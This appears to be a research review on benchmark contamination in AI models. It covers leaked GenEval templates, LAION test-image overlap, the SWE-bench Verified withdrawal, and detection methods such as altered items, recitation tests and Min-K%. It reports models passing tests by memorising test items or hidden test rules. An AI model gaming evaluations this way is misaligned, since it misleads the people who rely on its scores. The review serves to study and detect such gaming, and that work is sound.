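The researchers tested the method by deliberately giving some models an artificial advantage. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data. The copies then scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. After the copies and originals received the same further training, both gaps shrank to 0.6 points.

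Another of their experiments distinguishes this from contamination. Newer models had no real lead on two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of science questions, unrelated to the grid puzzles), when the researchers took the answer to which each model assigned the highest probability. When they listed the options in the style of MMLU, the newer models led by 11 and 12 points. The questions were the same, so memorised items can't explain the change, which came from the newer models being better at multiple choice.

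For drawing, an evaluator could fine-tune several open models on the same large set of SVG files, leaving out animals on vehicles, and then ask them to draw pelicans on bicycles. If one model's lead disappeared, that lead probably came from earlier practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models benefited much more from extra training, presumably because newer ones had already practised similar tasks a lot. A model that barely improved after thousands of new drawings might also have had a lot of earlier practice, unless it was already near the top of the scale.

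The choice of training data could change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on the same test varied by over 16 points. They propose a method that needs no separate training set. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer. It then answers each test question many times, and training rewards the answer it gives most often.

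This method almost eliminated a 27-point average gap between a 7-billion-parameter maths model and its fine-tuned descendants. A descendant trained on answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, which suggests that the method can preserve a real improvement. The method also trains models on the test's own questions, although scores were nearly the same on questions held back from training.

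A majority vote can't supply the reward for drawings, because no two drawings of a pelican are the same. A judge model would have to supply it, and every model would then be trained to produce what that judge prefers. Drawings from unadjusted models are also the right ones to compare for a designer choosing a model, who will use it as released.

Outsiders can't apply either method to Gemini because Google hasn't released the weights. They can only compare its successive versions on prompts very different from the pelican. They could start with Gally's old and new drawings.

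## Confirmed cases of test material in training data

Nobody has publicly shown that a large laboratory trained on pelican drawings, but researchers have found items from several other tests, or close copies of them, in training data. The clearest visual case involves an open training set, so researchers could remove the copies and measure the effect on a model's score. The case closest to the leading laboratories involves a coding benchmark.

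### GenEval's templates in an open training set

In May 2025, Salesforce Research and several universities released BLIP3-o, an open model that both interprets and generates images. After pretraining, it was still bad at drawing complex gestures, common objects, landmarks and simple text. In *BLIP3-o*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) report having GPT-4o generate about 10,000 prompts with pictures for each weakness. They added prompts from two other collections and published about 60,000 prompt-picture pairs as a training set called BLIP3o-60k. They don't list GenEval among their sources.

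In *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models*, Xie, Darrell and colleagues (2025) found about 7,000 pairs in the set that nearly duplicate GenEval's six templates, such as "a photo of a {object}" or "a photo of {count} {object}". GenEval has 80 single-object prompts, one for each kind of object its detector can recognize, so a training prompt that puts one of those objects into the first template matches a test item word for word. Other prompts that fit a template are not necessarily test items, because most templates allow far more combinations than GenEval uses.

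To measure the effect, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Harmon, on the whole set and, separately, on the set without the 7,000 pairs. They also trained it on the same pictures with their own method, which uses no captions. In that method, the model learns to redraw a picture from its own internal encoding of it.

| Training given to Harmon | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 80.93 |
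| Pictures with captions, whole set | 84.95 | 85.19 |
| Pictures with captions, 7,000 pairs removed | 80.88 | 85.24 |
| Pictures without captions, whole set | 85.21 | 86.50 |
| Pictures without captions, 7,000 pairs removed | 84.76 | 86.37 |

With captions, removing the pairs lowered the GenEval score by 4.07 points. The two models had the same starting point and differed only in whether they trained on those pairs. The score on DPG-Bench, a test with about 1,000 long, detailed prompts, rose by 0.05, so the GenEval drop is unlikely to be a general decline from losing 12% of the training data. The pairs therefore helped with something that GenEval measures and DPG-Bench doesn't.

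Removing the same pictures lowered the score by only 0.45 points when the model had never seen their captions, which also suggests that the benefit came from practice at matching GenEval's kind of prompt to a correct picture. This evidence is weaker, because the caption-free method also reached about 86 on a completely different set of pictures.

Each fine-tuning result apparently comes from one training run with one random seed. If the model drew one picture for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so a drop of 4.07 points is slightly too small to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Both models drew the same prompts, which should reduce the noise, but a few repeated runs would have made the result much more reliable.

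The 7,000 pairs account for about a third of the model's 12-point gain on GenEval from training on all of BLIP3o-60k. The other 53,000 pairs account for the remaining 8 points and all of the improvement on DPG-Bench, so most of what the model learned from the set was useful beyond the leaked templates.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the template pairs improved only GenEval performance, not image generation in general. DPG-Bench alone can't establish that, because its prompts are long and it could miss an improvement that the pairs may have made on all short prompts about colours, counts and positions. In *Flow-GRPO*, some of what the image generator learned from practising on GenEval did carry over to a separate benchmark of that kind.

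### How other researchers treated the data

BLIP3-o scored 84% on GenEval, ahead of Janus Pro at 80%. If the template pairs helped BLIP3-o as much as they helped Harmon, they could account for the whole lead. Chen and colleagues also had people compare the two models' pictures for the DPG-Bench prompts. The raters preferred BLIP3-o for both appearance and faithfulness to the prompt, although Janus Pro had the higher automatic score. Their preference is reasonable evidence of BLIP3-o's quality, but it doesn't validate the GenEval result.

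Xie and colleagues left BLIP3o-60k out of their main experiments and reached 86% on GenEval. The 90% in their abstract comes from a version they first fine-tuned on BLIP3o-60k, and they list that version separately among models trained on GPT-4o data. *UniLiP* (2025), published two months before their warning, used the same 60,000 pairs for training and GenEval for evaluation.

In *Fine-T2I*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a much larger replacement dataset. They object to fixed templates and a narrow range of objects and positions, and advise against relying heavily on GenEval. They fine-tuned the same model separately on their data, BLIP3o-60k and a third set, then had people pick the best picture for each of 500 public prompts. The version trained on their data won clearly. However, one of their five prompt styles starts with "a photo of", though that is a natural way to begin a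 request for a picture.

In a footnote, the same paper labels some sample pictures as coming from BLIP3o-60k's "geneval_train set", which bears on whether the GenEval prompts got into the dataset by chance. If the published files use that name, somebody assembled those image and prompt pairs to train for GenEval and was open about it. We can't tell from the name whether anyone checked the pairs against the actual test prompts.

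*Flow-GRPO* trained for GenEval just as deliberately but kept the test prompts out. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) found none of the 553 test prompts among the 33,199 distinct prompts in the Flow-GRPO training data. Even without the test prompts, the training produced a 32-point gain, about eight times the effect of the template pairs in BLIP3o-60k. The comparison is rough because the training methods also differed.

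Zhang and Liu also examined what that training had taught the model by giving the original and trained versions 32 tries at each prompt. For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, the original drew at least one correct picture for 347 of 353 prompts, so training mainly made the model more reliable in these categories. But the original failed every try on 31 of the 100 position prompts, and the trained version got those right 93% of the time.

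This kind of training is now common enough that researchers share the data. *PE-OPSD* (2026), a paper on image generators, combines the 50,000 training prompts from *Flow-GRPO* with 20,000 from the official release of GenEval 2. It uses none of the evaluation prompts for training.

### Test photographs in web collections

A web crawl can also pick up a benchmark's images by accident. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched for test images in large collections that developers use for training. They used CLIP to turn every image into a list of numbers, then looked for the training image whose list was closest to that of each test image. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

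The researchers counted two pictures with a similarity of 0.98 or more as identical (hard leakage) and those between 0.95 and 0.98 as nearly identical (soft leakage). In a trial on photographs from Flickr, the 0.95 threshold caught every unaltered copy but only 16% of copies that the researchers had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise changed. The search therefore probably missed many altered copies.

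It may also have counted some pictures that aren't copies. Ramos and colleagues note that soft matches often show the same person or object in a different pose. The trial produced at most about two false matches per ten million comparisons, but the largest collection, LAION, has 407 million pictures to compare with each test image.

Every benchmark checked had some overlap with the training collections. In LAION, the search found matches for 1.8% to 10.7% of test images, depending on the benchmark.

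A model trained on LAION correctly classified 54.2% of 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard set for recognising objects. Its accuracy was 67.7% on the 2,281 soft-leaked images, compared with 54.8% on a random sample of the same size. On the 271 identical images, its accuracy was 60.2%, only about two standard errors above the rest.

The gap on soft-leaked images is too large to be chance, but leakage may not explain all of it. Widely copied pictures could be clearer or more typical than others, and so easier for any model. A model that had never trained on LAION would have been a useful control. Whatever the cause, excluding the soft-leaked images lowered overall accuracy by only 0.64 points, which could reverse the order of two models with close scores but would not make a weak model look strong.

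Leaked images can also lower a score. ImageNet's training set contains exact copies of 789 of its validation images, but 778 of those copies have a different label from the validation image. ResNet50, a standard classifier, scored 80.4% overall, 29.2% on those 778 images and 100% on the 11 with matching labels. It seems to have memorised training labels that count as wrong in the test, though some of the pictures may fit more than one label.

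Another audit found almost no overlap. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) reports a search of three public training collections for 25,417 test images. A copy-detection model flagged 1,195 possible matches, but human inspection confirmed only 15 leaked images. Removing them changed average scores by at most 0.02 points. Leakage rates evidently vary widely between benchmarks and collections, and automatic counts need checking by eye.

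These findings make similar overlaps likely in the leading laboratories' training data, which also comes from the web, but outsiders can't search unpublished data to check. In the case of visual question sets, a leaked image may appear without its question and answer, and the image alone may help a model much less than the complete item.

### The withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to write a fix, which is checked with tests the model can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers filter an older one, and other laboratories also reported scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company has stopped reporting its own scores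 and recommends that others do the same.

Part of the reason was that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

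OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If none of those could be solved from the description alone, and the rest were sound, a model without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

The flaws matter because a model trained on the original fix can produce the name the tests expect, and so pass where an equally good programmer would fail. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, taken from the Django project, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning text mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1.

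The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score improved over the previous six months. Some of those solutions may have been good guesses, so 6.2 points is the most that exposure could have added to GPT-5.2's score on these tasks. The Django knowledge could also have come from release notes, which are normal training data for a coding model, but the model would still have had an answer it was supposed to work out during the test.

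OpenAI then checked for memorised material in GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each problem with its reference fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out memorised material from the target model. One judge model rated the replies, and a second checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced reference fixes or exact details of problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the description and the fix, including the changed pattern for valid usernames. The published GPT-5.2 example is less convincing, because GPT-5's hint described the problem so fully that a good programmer could have guessed most of the fix.

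This is strong evidence that the training data of all three companies' models included at least some of the material. OpenAI published examples but not the share of problems each model could recall, and the examples alone don't show how much of any score came from memory. OpenAI may be right that further gains mostly reflect exposure to the material, but recall tests can't establish this as retraining a model without the material could.

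### Accidental leaks and deliberate training

The SWE-bench Verified leaks could easily have been accidental. The problems and their fixes are in public code repositories that many AI developers use for training. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), a study of 83 software benchmarks, traced one leak to a copy of the benchmark on GitHub. It linked another to 36 repositories whose names include "leetcode", the name of a programming exercise website. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that some open base models also recite items from text benchmarks.

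A company could also fine-tune on the fixes deliberately, but the presence of test items in training data is poor evidence of intent. *Flow-GRPO* openly targeted a benchmark, yet its training data included no test prompts. LAION contained thousands of test images, probably by accident.

Outsiders can't use either of the methods that worked in these cases to check whether models were trained on the pelican test. One method is to remove the suspected data and retrain, which only the developers of Gemini, GPT and Claude could do. The other is a recall test, which looks for a specific answer, such as the exact wording of a SWE-bench Verified fix. The pelican prompt has no reference drawing to look for, and reciting the prompt would show only that a model had read about a famous test.

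Researchers could still run a removal experiment on an open model. They would fine-tune one copy on a large set of SVG drawings, a second on the same set without animals on vehicles, and a third on the full set minus the same number of random drawings. The difference between the second and third copies' results on the pelican prompt would give evaluators a rough idea of how large a boost to look for in a grid like Castillo's.

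## Detection by changing the test

An outsider who can't retrain Gemini or search its training data can still change the test and see how the score changes. A model that remembers an item's answer, or has practised one narrow form of a task, relies on details that an evaluator can alter. If the altered test is no harder, that model's score should fall more than other models' scores.

The other models are needed because a changed test is almost never exactly as hard as the original. If S is the suspected model's score and C is the average score of some comparison models, the evaluator calculates a difference of differences:

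```
D = (S_original − S_changed) − (C_original − C_changed)
```

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Original items | Changed items | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 84% | 70% | 14 points |
| Average of three comparison models | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Difference of differences (D) | | | 8 points |

The comparison models' fall suggests that the changed items are about 6 points harder. That leaves 8 points of the suspected model's fall unexplained. Chance is unlikely to explain them, because the standard error of D would be about 3 points with 500 items in each version.

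Contamination and benchmark-targeted training can both produce a positive D, so a positive D doesn't show which one occurred. D also shrinks if the comparison models had the same training, which was the problem with comparing seven laboratories on Castillo's grid of animals and vehicles.

### Pictures altered to change the answer

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, applied this idea to visual question sets with multiple-choice answers. They altered each picture so that a different option became correct:

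1. A program picks a new answer at random from the other options. If a question asks for the speed limit on a road and the right answer is 35, the new answer might be 45.
2. GPT-4o receives the question, the old answer and the new one, and describes a picture in which the new answer would be right.
3. Flux, an image generator, draws that picture. An add-on called ControlNet keeps it close to the outlines of the original, so the road looks much the same but has a different sign.
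4. A person discards any picture that leaves the question without one clear answer. This left 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, a set about everyday scenes, and 495 of the 1,500 in MMStar, a broader set.

A model that has memorised "35" for this question will now be wrong.

To get models that had certainly seen the test, the researchers fine-tuned two small open models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on the benchmark questions. They used one, two or three passes through the data and four training methods that changed different parts of the model. This made 12 contaminated copies for each pairing of model and benchmark, 48 in total. They flagged a model as contaminated if it scored lower on the altered pictures than on the originals.

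All 48 copies scored lower, by 2 to 53 points. Both clean models scored higher on both benchmarks. These are some of the results for LLaVA:

| Training | Benchmark | Original pictures | Altered pictures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | RealWorldQA | 52.1% | 56.4% | +4.3 |
| Three passes through the test | RealWorldQA | 79.6% | 44.8% | −34.8 |
| Clean | MMStar | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| One pass through the test | MMStar | 52.5% | 44.2% | −8.3 |

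The clean model's 31.5-point gain on MMStar means the altered questions were much easier than the originals. The image generator often made the important detail larger and clearer, and the human check removed ambiguous pictures from the altered set.

Making the questions easier makes the test less likely to flag clean models, but also more likely to miss mild contamination. A copy of LLaVA that gained only 10 points on the altered MMStar questions would pass as clean, although the real clean model gained three times as much. Harder questions can make clean models look contaminated. In an earlier version of the method, GPT-4o didn't receive the old answer, and clean models scored so much lower on the resulting pictures than on the originals that the rule would have flagged them.

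D also overstates how much contamination raised the score. For the MMStar copy in the table, D is 8.3 + 31.5 = 39.8 points, but training on the test raised the copy's score on the original test by only 14.7 points. The other 25.1 points come from the copy doing worse than the clean model on the altered pictures, where a memorized answer is always wrong. This makes the method sensitive, but subtracting D from a published score wouldn't give the "true" one.

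The best-matched test used NaturalBench, which contains pairs of real photographs of similar scenes in which the same question has different answers. Park and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on one half of the pairs and tested it on the other. The clean model scored 65.6% and 65.9% on the two halves, so they were about equally hard. One contaminated copy scored 98.6% on the half it had trained on and 52.7% on the other.

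#### Earlier detectors

The same experiments tested several older methods, and none worked reliably. One method removes the picture and checks whether the model can still answer, since a model that has memorised the test may not need it. But after three passes of training on MMStar, one copy of LLaVA scored 8.7% without pictures, compared with 19.4% for the clean model.

CircularEval asks each question several times with the options in a different order and requires a right answer every time. This lowered the clean LLaVA's MMStar score by 11.7 points. It should also lower the score of a model that has memorized only the letter of the right answer, but one contaminated copy's score did not fall, perhaps because that copy had memorized the answer's wording.

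Another method, choice confusion, replaces the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, which should make the right one obvious. The clean LLaVA gained 34.1 points on MMStar. Six contaminated copies gained between 1 and 21 points, so a rule that looks for a fall in score missed all of them. Each gained at least 13 points less than the clean model, so comparing their gains with the clean model's would have caught all six. Park and colleagues still counted all six as failures because they wanted a method that needs no clean model for comparison.

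#### A weak leak and the spread among clean models

In the experiment most like an accidental leak, LLaVA was trained for one pass on a mixture of RealWorldQA and about 665,000 other examples. It scored 51.8% on the original pictures, slightly below the clean model, so the leak hadn't inflated its score. It scored 50.0% on the altered pictures, and the rule flagged it for that difference of eight questions out of 440, which could easily be chance. Comparing it with the clean model gives a D of 6.1 points, which is more suggestive but still within the range of chance.

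Park and colleagues also ran the RealWorldQA test on four models that they hadn't contaminated and assumed were clean. On the altered pictures, scores rose by 0.7 points for InternVL-2.5-8B, 3.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 4.3 for GPT-4o and 16.2 for Phi-3.5-Vision. Choosing Phi instead of InternVL as the comparison model would therefore change D by about 15 points. Matching models by original score doesn't solve this, because Phi and the clean LLaVA both started near 52% but LLaVA gained only 4.3 points. An evaluator needs several comparison models, and a change is suspicious only if it falls well outside their range.

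### New infographics

Testers can write new items instead of altering old ones. An earlier example is GSM1k (2024), a new set of school maths problems written as a counterpart to GSM8K. Lower accuracy on the new problems than on the old ones is a possible sign of contamination.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IGENBENCH*, tested ten image generators on new items. Their benchmark has 600 prompts for infographics, such as a bubble chart of the 15 most visited websites. They built each prompt from a published infographic by writing out its design and data. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers yes-or-no questions about each generated picture, such as whether it includes all nine car brands. A model's score is the share of questions answered yes.

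The researchers then collected 100 infographics that the website Visual Capitalist had published after the models' release. Most models' scores changed little, by 0.7% on average. But the score of OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 fell from 0.52 to 0.29, which Tang and colleagues describe as possible contamination.

Chance can't explain a fall of 0.23. Even if all the questions about an infographic had the same answer, so that each infographic counted as a single observation, the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.05.

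The new infographics may simply have been harder for GPT-Image-1.5. They all come from one website, whereas the original 600 also come from the statistics company Statista and the research collection ChartGalaxy, so the mix of chart types probably differs. That could affect the scores, because models average 0.53 on pie charts but 0.25 on bump charts, which show how rankings change over time.

A different mix of charts should have lowered the other models' scores too, but not all ten are useful for comparison. FLUX.1-dev, HiDream-I1 and Image-01 scored between 0.10 and 0.13 on the full benchmark, so their scores couldn't have fallen by 0.23. The closest comparisons are Seedream-4.5, at 0.61, and Google's Nanobanana, at 0.48. If the new charts had been much harder in general, those two scores should have fallen noticeably.

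The new prompts could still be hard for GPT-Image-1.5 in particular. The original prompts range from tens of tokens to several thousand because they include the data. If the new infographics have larger data tables and GPT-Image-1.5 handles long tables unusually badly, its score would fall even without contamination. Comparing old and new prompts of the same length and chart type would test this.

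It is also unclear how much memory could help, because the prompt gives the model all the figures and the model still has to draw them correctly. The prompts were new, so a leak would most likely consist of the published infographics, and a model that had memorised those might be expected to produce similar pictures. Tang and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the generated pictures were to the originals, and the ten models' averages ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. GPT-Image-1.5 was no closer to the originals than Nanobanana-Pro and Z-Image-Turbo, which scored highest. This is weak evidence against copying, since CLIP measures general resemblance and can miss small details.

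The result is a good reason to investigate GPT-Image-1.5, but it doesn't establish contamination. A more direct test would keep the original 600 designs and change the numbers in their data tables, much as Park and colleagues changed the speed-limit sign. If the model drew the old numbers, which no longer appeared in the prompt, they must have come from its training data.

### Coding tasks with a changed requirement

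MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, applies the method to coding agents. It takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE and changes their requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, then updates the reference solutions and tests to match.

Accidental contamination should be less likely for DeepSWE than for SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects involved. DeepSWE's tests also check what a program does, so a correct solution doesn't have to match a particular implementation.

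*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication with two models:

| Model | Original DeepSWE tasks | MaxxBench versions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The paper concludes that leading models may be overfitting to specific benchmarks. That may be right, but the replication included no uncontaminated model to show how much harder the changed tasks are. The two models' drops in score differ by only 2.5 points, which is far too little to distinguish the models on a test of 89 tasks.

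An extra requirement gives an agent another way to fail. On the changed tasks, DeepSeek's success rate is 82% of its original rate, and Kimi's is 81%. Both models could have overfitted to about the same degree, or the changes could have made every agent fail on about 18% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, even if neither model had ever seen DeepSWE.

Running the tasks on a model released before DeepSWE would help to separate these explanations. An evaluator could also run the original tests on each failed solution to a changed task. If many solutions passed the old tests but left out the new requirement, the agents were probably solving the task they knew. But an agent can also overlook an instruction about filenames through carelessness, so the evaluator would need to check whether it overlooks similar instructions in unfamiliar tasks.

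### Applying the method to drawings

A pelican drawing has no stored answer to change, but an evaluator can ask for something that conflicts with the famous picture, such as a pelican pushing a bicycle or riding one to the left. A model that had learned one standard scene would tend to draw the pelican riding to the right anyway.

This also makes scoring easier, because "Is the pelican on the saddle?" has a yes-or-no answer, while the quality of a drawing is a matter of degree. Models may have trouble drawing any cyclist facing left, so the test should include other animals for comparison. If a model draws herons and otters facing left when asked but still draws the pelican facing right, the difficulty of the instruction doesn't explain the error.

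#### Matched difficulty

When drawings are marked from 1 to 5, an improvement from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as one from 4 to 5, so D can change in size or even sign if the judge spaces its marks differently. Right-or-wrong questions don't have this problem. Matching the average difficulty of two prompts doesn't fix it for models that start at different points on the scale.

One solution is to have the judge compare two models' drawings of the same subject and pick the better one, so it doesn't have to weigh drawings of different subjects against each other. Suppose the judge prefers the suspected model's pelicans on bicycles to a comparison model's in 80% of pairings, and its herons on scooters in 60%. The suspected model draws better in general, but its win rate is 20 points higher on the famous pelican prompt.

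#### Enough drawings

Detecting that 20-point difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level would take about 80 independent pairings for each subject. With two models and two subjects, that is 320 drawings, which would cost about $25 at Castillo's prices.

The evaluator should spread the comparison drawings over several similar prompts. Eighty drawings of a heron on a scooter would let the evaluator estimate precisely how well the model draws that scene, but the model might be unusually bad at drawing herons.

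#### A judge without a stake

As in Castillo's grid, a judge's general preference for one company's style mostly cancels out. Tang and colleagues checked for such a preference by repeating part of their evaluation with judges from OpenAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Those two judges and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the ten image generators in nearly the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave every generator lower marks than the other two judges did, so its lower marks for Google's own generators are only limited evidence that it doesn't favor them.

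A judge's preference that applies only to the famous prompt would bias D. A judge model may have learned from Willison's many posts what he likes in a pelican drawing, without having similar standards for herons on scooters. The developer may also have used the same judge to score pelicans during reinforcement learning, in which case the tested model has learned to draw pelicans that this judge scores highly. Human raters who don't know which model made each drawing avoid the second problem, and raters who have never heard of the test avoid both.

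#### Models with a known history

Park and colleagues could check their method because they knew which models had trained on the test. For drawings, researchers could extend the removal experiment on an open model by making copies whose training sets contain zero, one, ten or a hundred pelicans on bicycles, and running the changed prompts on every copy. The results would show how often the method wrongly flags the copy trained on none, and how many pelicans a training set must contain before the method detects them. If it missed the copy trained on a hundred, a clean result for Gemini or GPT would be very weak evidence that the model hadn't trained on the test.

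## Detection by looking for memorised test items

If a model scores lower on altered test items, that is indirect evidence that it remembers the originals. The most direct evidence is a model writing out a test item that isn't in its input. Other methods rely on the probabilities a model gives to published text, or on marks that a test's makers planted before release. An evaluator's choice of method depends mainly on their access to the model.

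| Method | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Recitation | The model's written output, preferably with control over when it stops |
| Hidden test rules | The model's reasoning text and the hidden tests |
| Min-K% | The probability of each token in a text that the evaluator supplies |
| Min-K%++ | The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position |
| Exchangeability test | The probability of a long text, recalculated for many shuffled versions |
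| Planted marks | The model's written output, and a mark placed in the files before they became public |

### Recitation by base models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a recitation test of four public base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. A base model continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer up to a length limit. Because the input looks like a list of questions and answers, the model tends to add more of both. A program compared these additions with the rest of the test set, excluding every item in the input.

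In an older method, the evaluator gives the model the first half of a question and checks whether it can complete the rest. However, the model may be able to make a good guess from the first half without having memorised the question. The newer method, few-shot continuation, doesn't show the model any part of the item.

An item counts as leaked only if the model writes the whole question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together. Capital letters and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count. For HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems, the model has to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program doesn't count.

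These are the shares of each test set that the models recited, for five of the 20 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
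| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 14.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% | 12.6% |

ERNIE and MiMo reproduced text from HumanEval too closely for coincidence. After answering problem 66, ERNIE wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with their solutions. Both models reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from the original problem 67.

The result in the WinoGrande row is a false positive. The benchmark's sentences come in pairs that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. All four models have similar rates, including the two that reproduced little else.

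Training data can be contaminated even when this method finds few memorised items. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions but has its own reference solutions. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the HumanEval+ solution, presumably because it had learned HumanEval's solutions instead. The strict rule, which requires both the question and the solution, therefore missed nearly all of an obvious leak.

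### A score with leaked items marked wrong

The same paper introduces the Anti-Hack score. The researchers take a model's ordinary benchmark results, mark every leaked item wrong, and divide by the original number of items. This moves ERNIE from first place to last:

| Model | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Average with leaked items left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | about 84 |
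| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | about 80 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | about 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | about 78 |

The last column gives each model's accuracy on the items it did not recite, averaged over the 20 benchmarks. These figures aren't in the paper, but they follow from the published scores and leak rates. ERNIE is still first on this measure.

The Anti-Hack score overcorrects because it counts every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE recited 427 of OpenBookQA's 500 items, so its score falls from 98.6% to 14.2%. But it got 71 of the other 73 items right, and DeepSeek, which recited none of the benchmark, scored 95.8%. ERNIE would probably have answered most of the leaked questions correctly without the leak.

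GPQA-Main gives better evidence that a leak raised the score. ERNIE got about 76% of the 155 recited items right and 50% of the other 293. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole set. The leak therefore seems to account for about 9 points of ERNIE's 59%, whereas the Anti-Hack score is 26 points lower.

Leaving out the leaked items may instead overstate ERNIE's score. If a whole test file was in the training data, the items that ERNIE didn't recite may have helped it too. Its uncontaminated average is probably between 69 and 84. All three rivals' scores fall inside that range, so the reversal of rank is not established, although the leak is beyond reasonable doubt.

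### Rules that exist only in hidden tests

Recitation is harder to observe after post-training, because the model has learned to answer and stop. Its reasoning can still reveal details that the task didn't give it. Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to carry out on a computer and checks the results with hidden tests. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that Kimi's open-weights model Kimi K3.1 Pro had stated rules from those hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. They found this in 23.3% of its attempts and in none by its predecessor, Kimi K3. When they edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule.

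The paper's own replication tried two settings, with one attempt at each task. In one, the models solved the tasks normally. In the other, the researchers steered the models' reasoning into listing the instructions they had received. A judge model then looked for hidden rules that the task had not mentioned.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 |
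| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 |

Kimi K3's results give a rough idea of how often a lucky guess or a judge's mistake might produce a match. The difference while solving has a p-value of about 0.02, and the difference when listing instructions is far too large to be chance.

Some cases are stronger evidence of memorisation than others. In a task to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the exact range of notes that the hidden test allowed for each of the four voices. Textbooks give conventional ranges for choral voices, so the model could have guessed them. A calculation about a foodstuff is stronger evidence. K3.1 Pro had a physical reason to apply an extra correction but left it out, citing a rule in its instructions. The instructions contained no such rule, but the hidden test accepted the uncorrected value.

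The model could have learned a hidden rule without being shown the tests, because reinforcement learning on these tasks would have rewarded attempts that happened to follow it.

### Unusually probable text

Even a model that won't recite an item may find its wording unusually probable. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens that the model finds very improbable, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Their Min-K% score averages only the least probable tokens:

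```
Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1))
```

Here *p* is the probability of a token given everything before it, and the sum covers the *E* least probable tokens, which make up K% of the text. The researchers set K at 20. A score closer to zero suggests that the model trained on the text.

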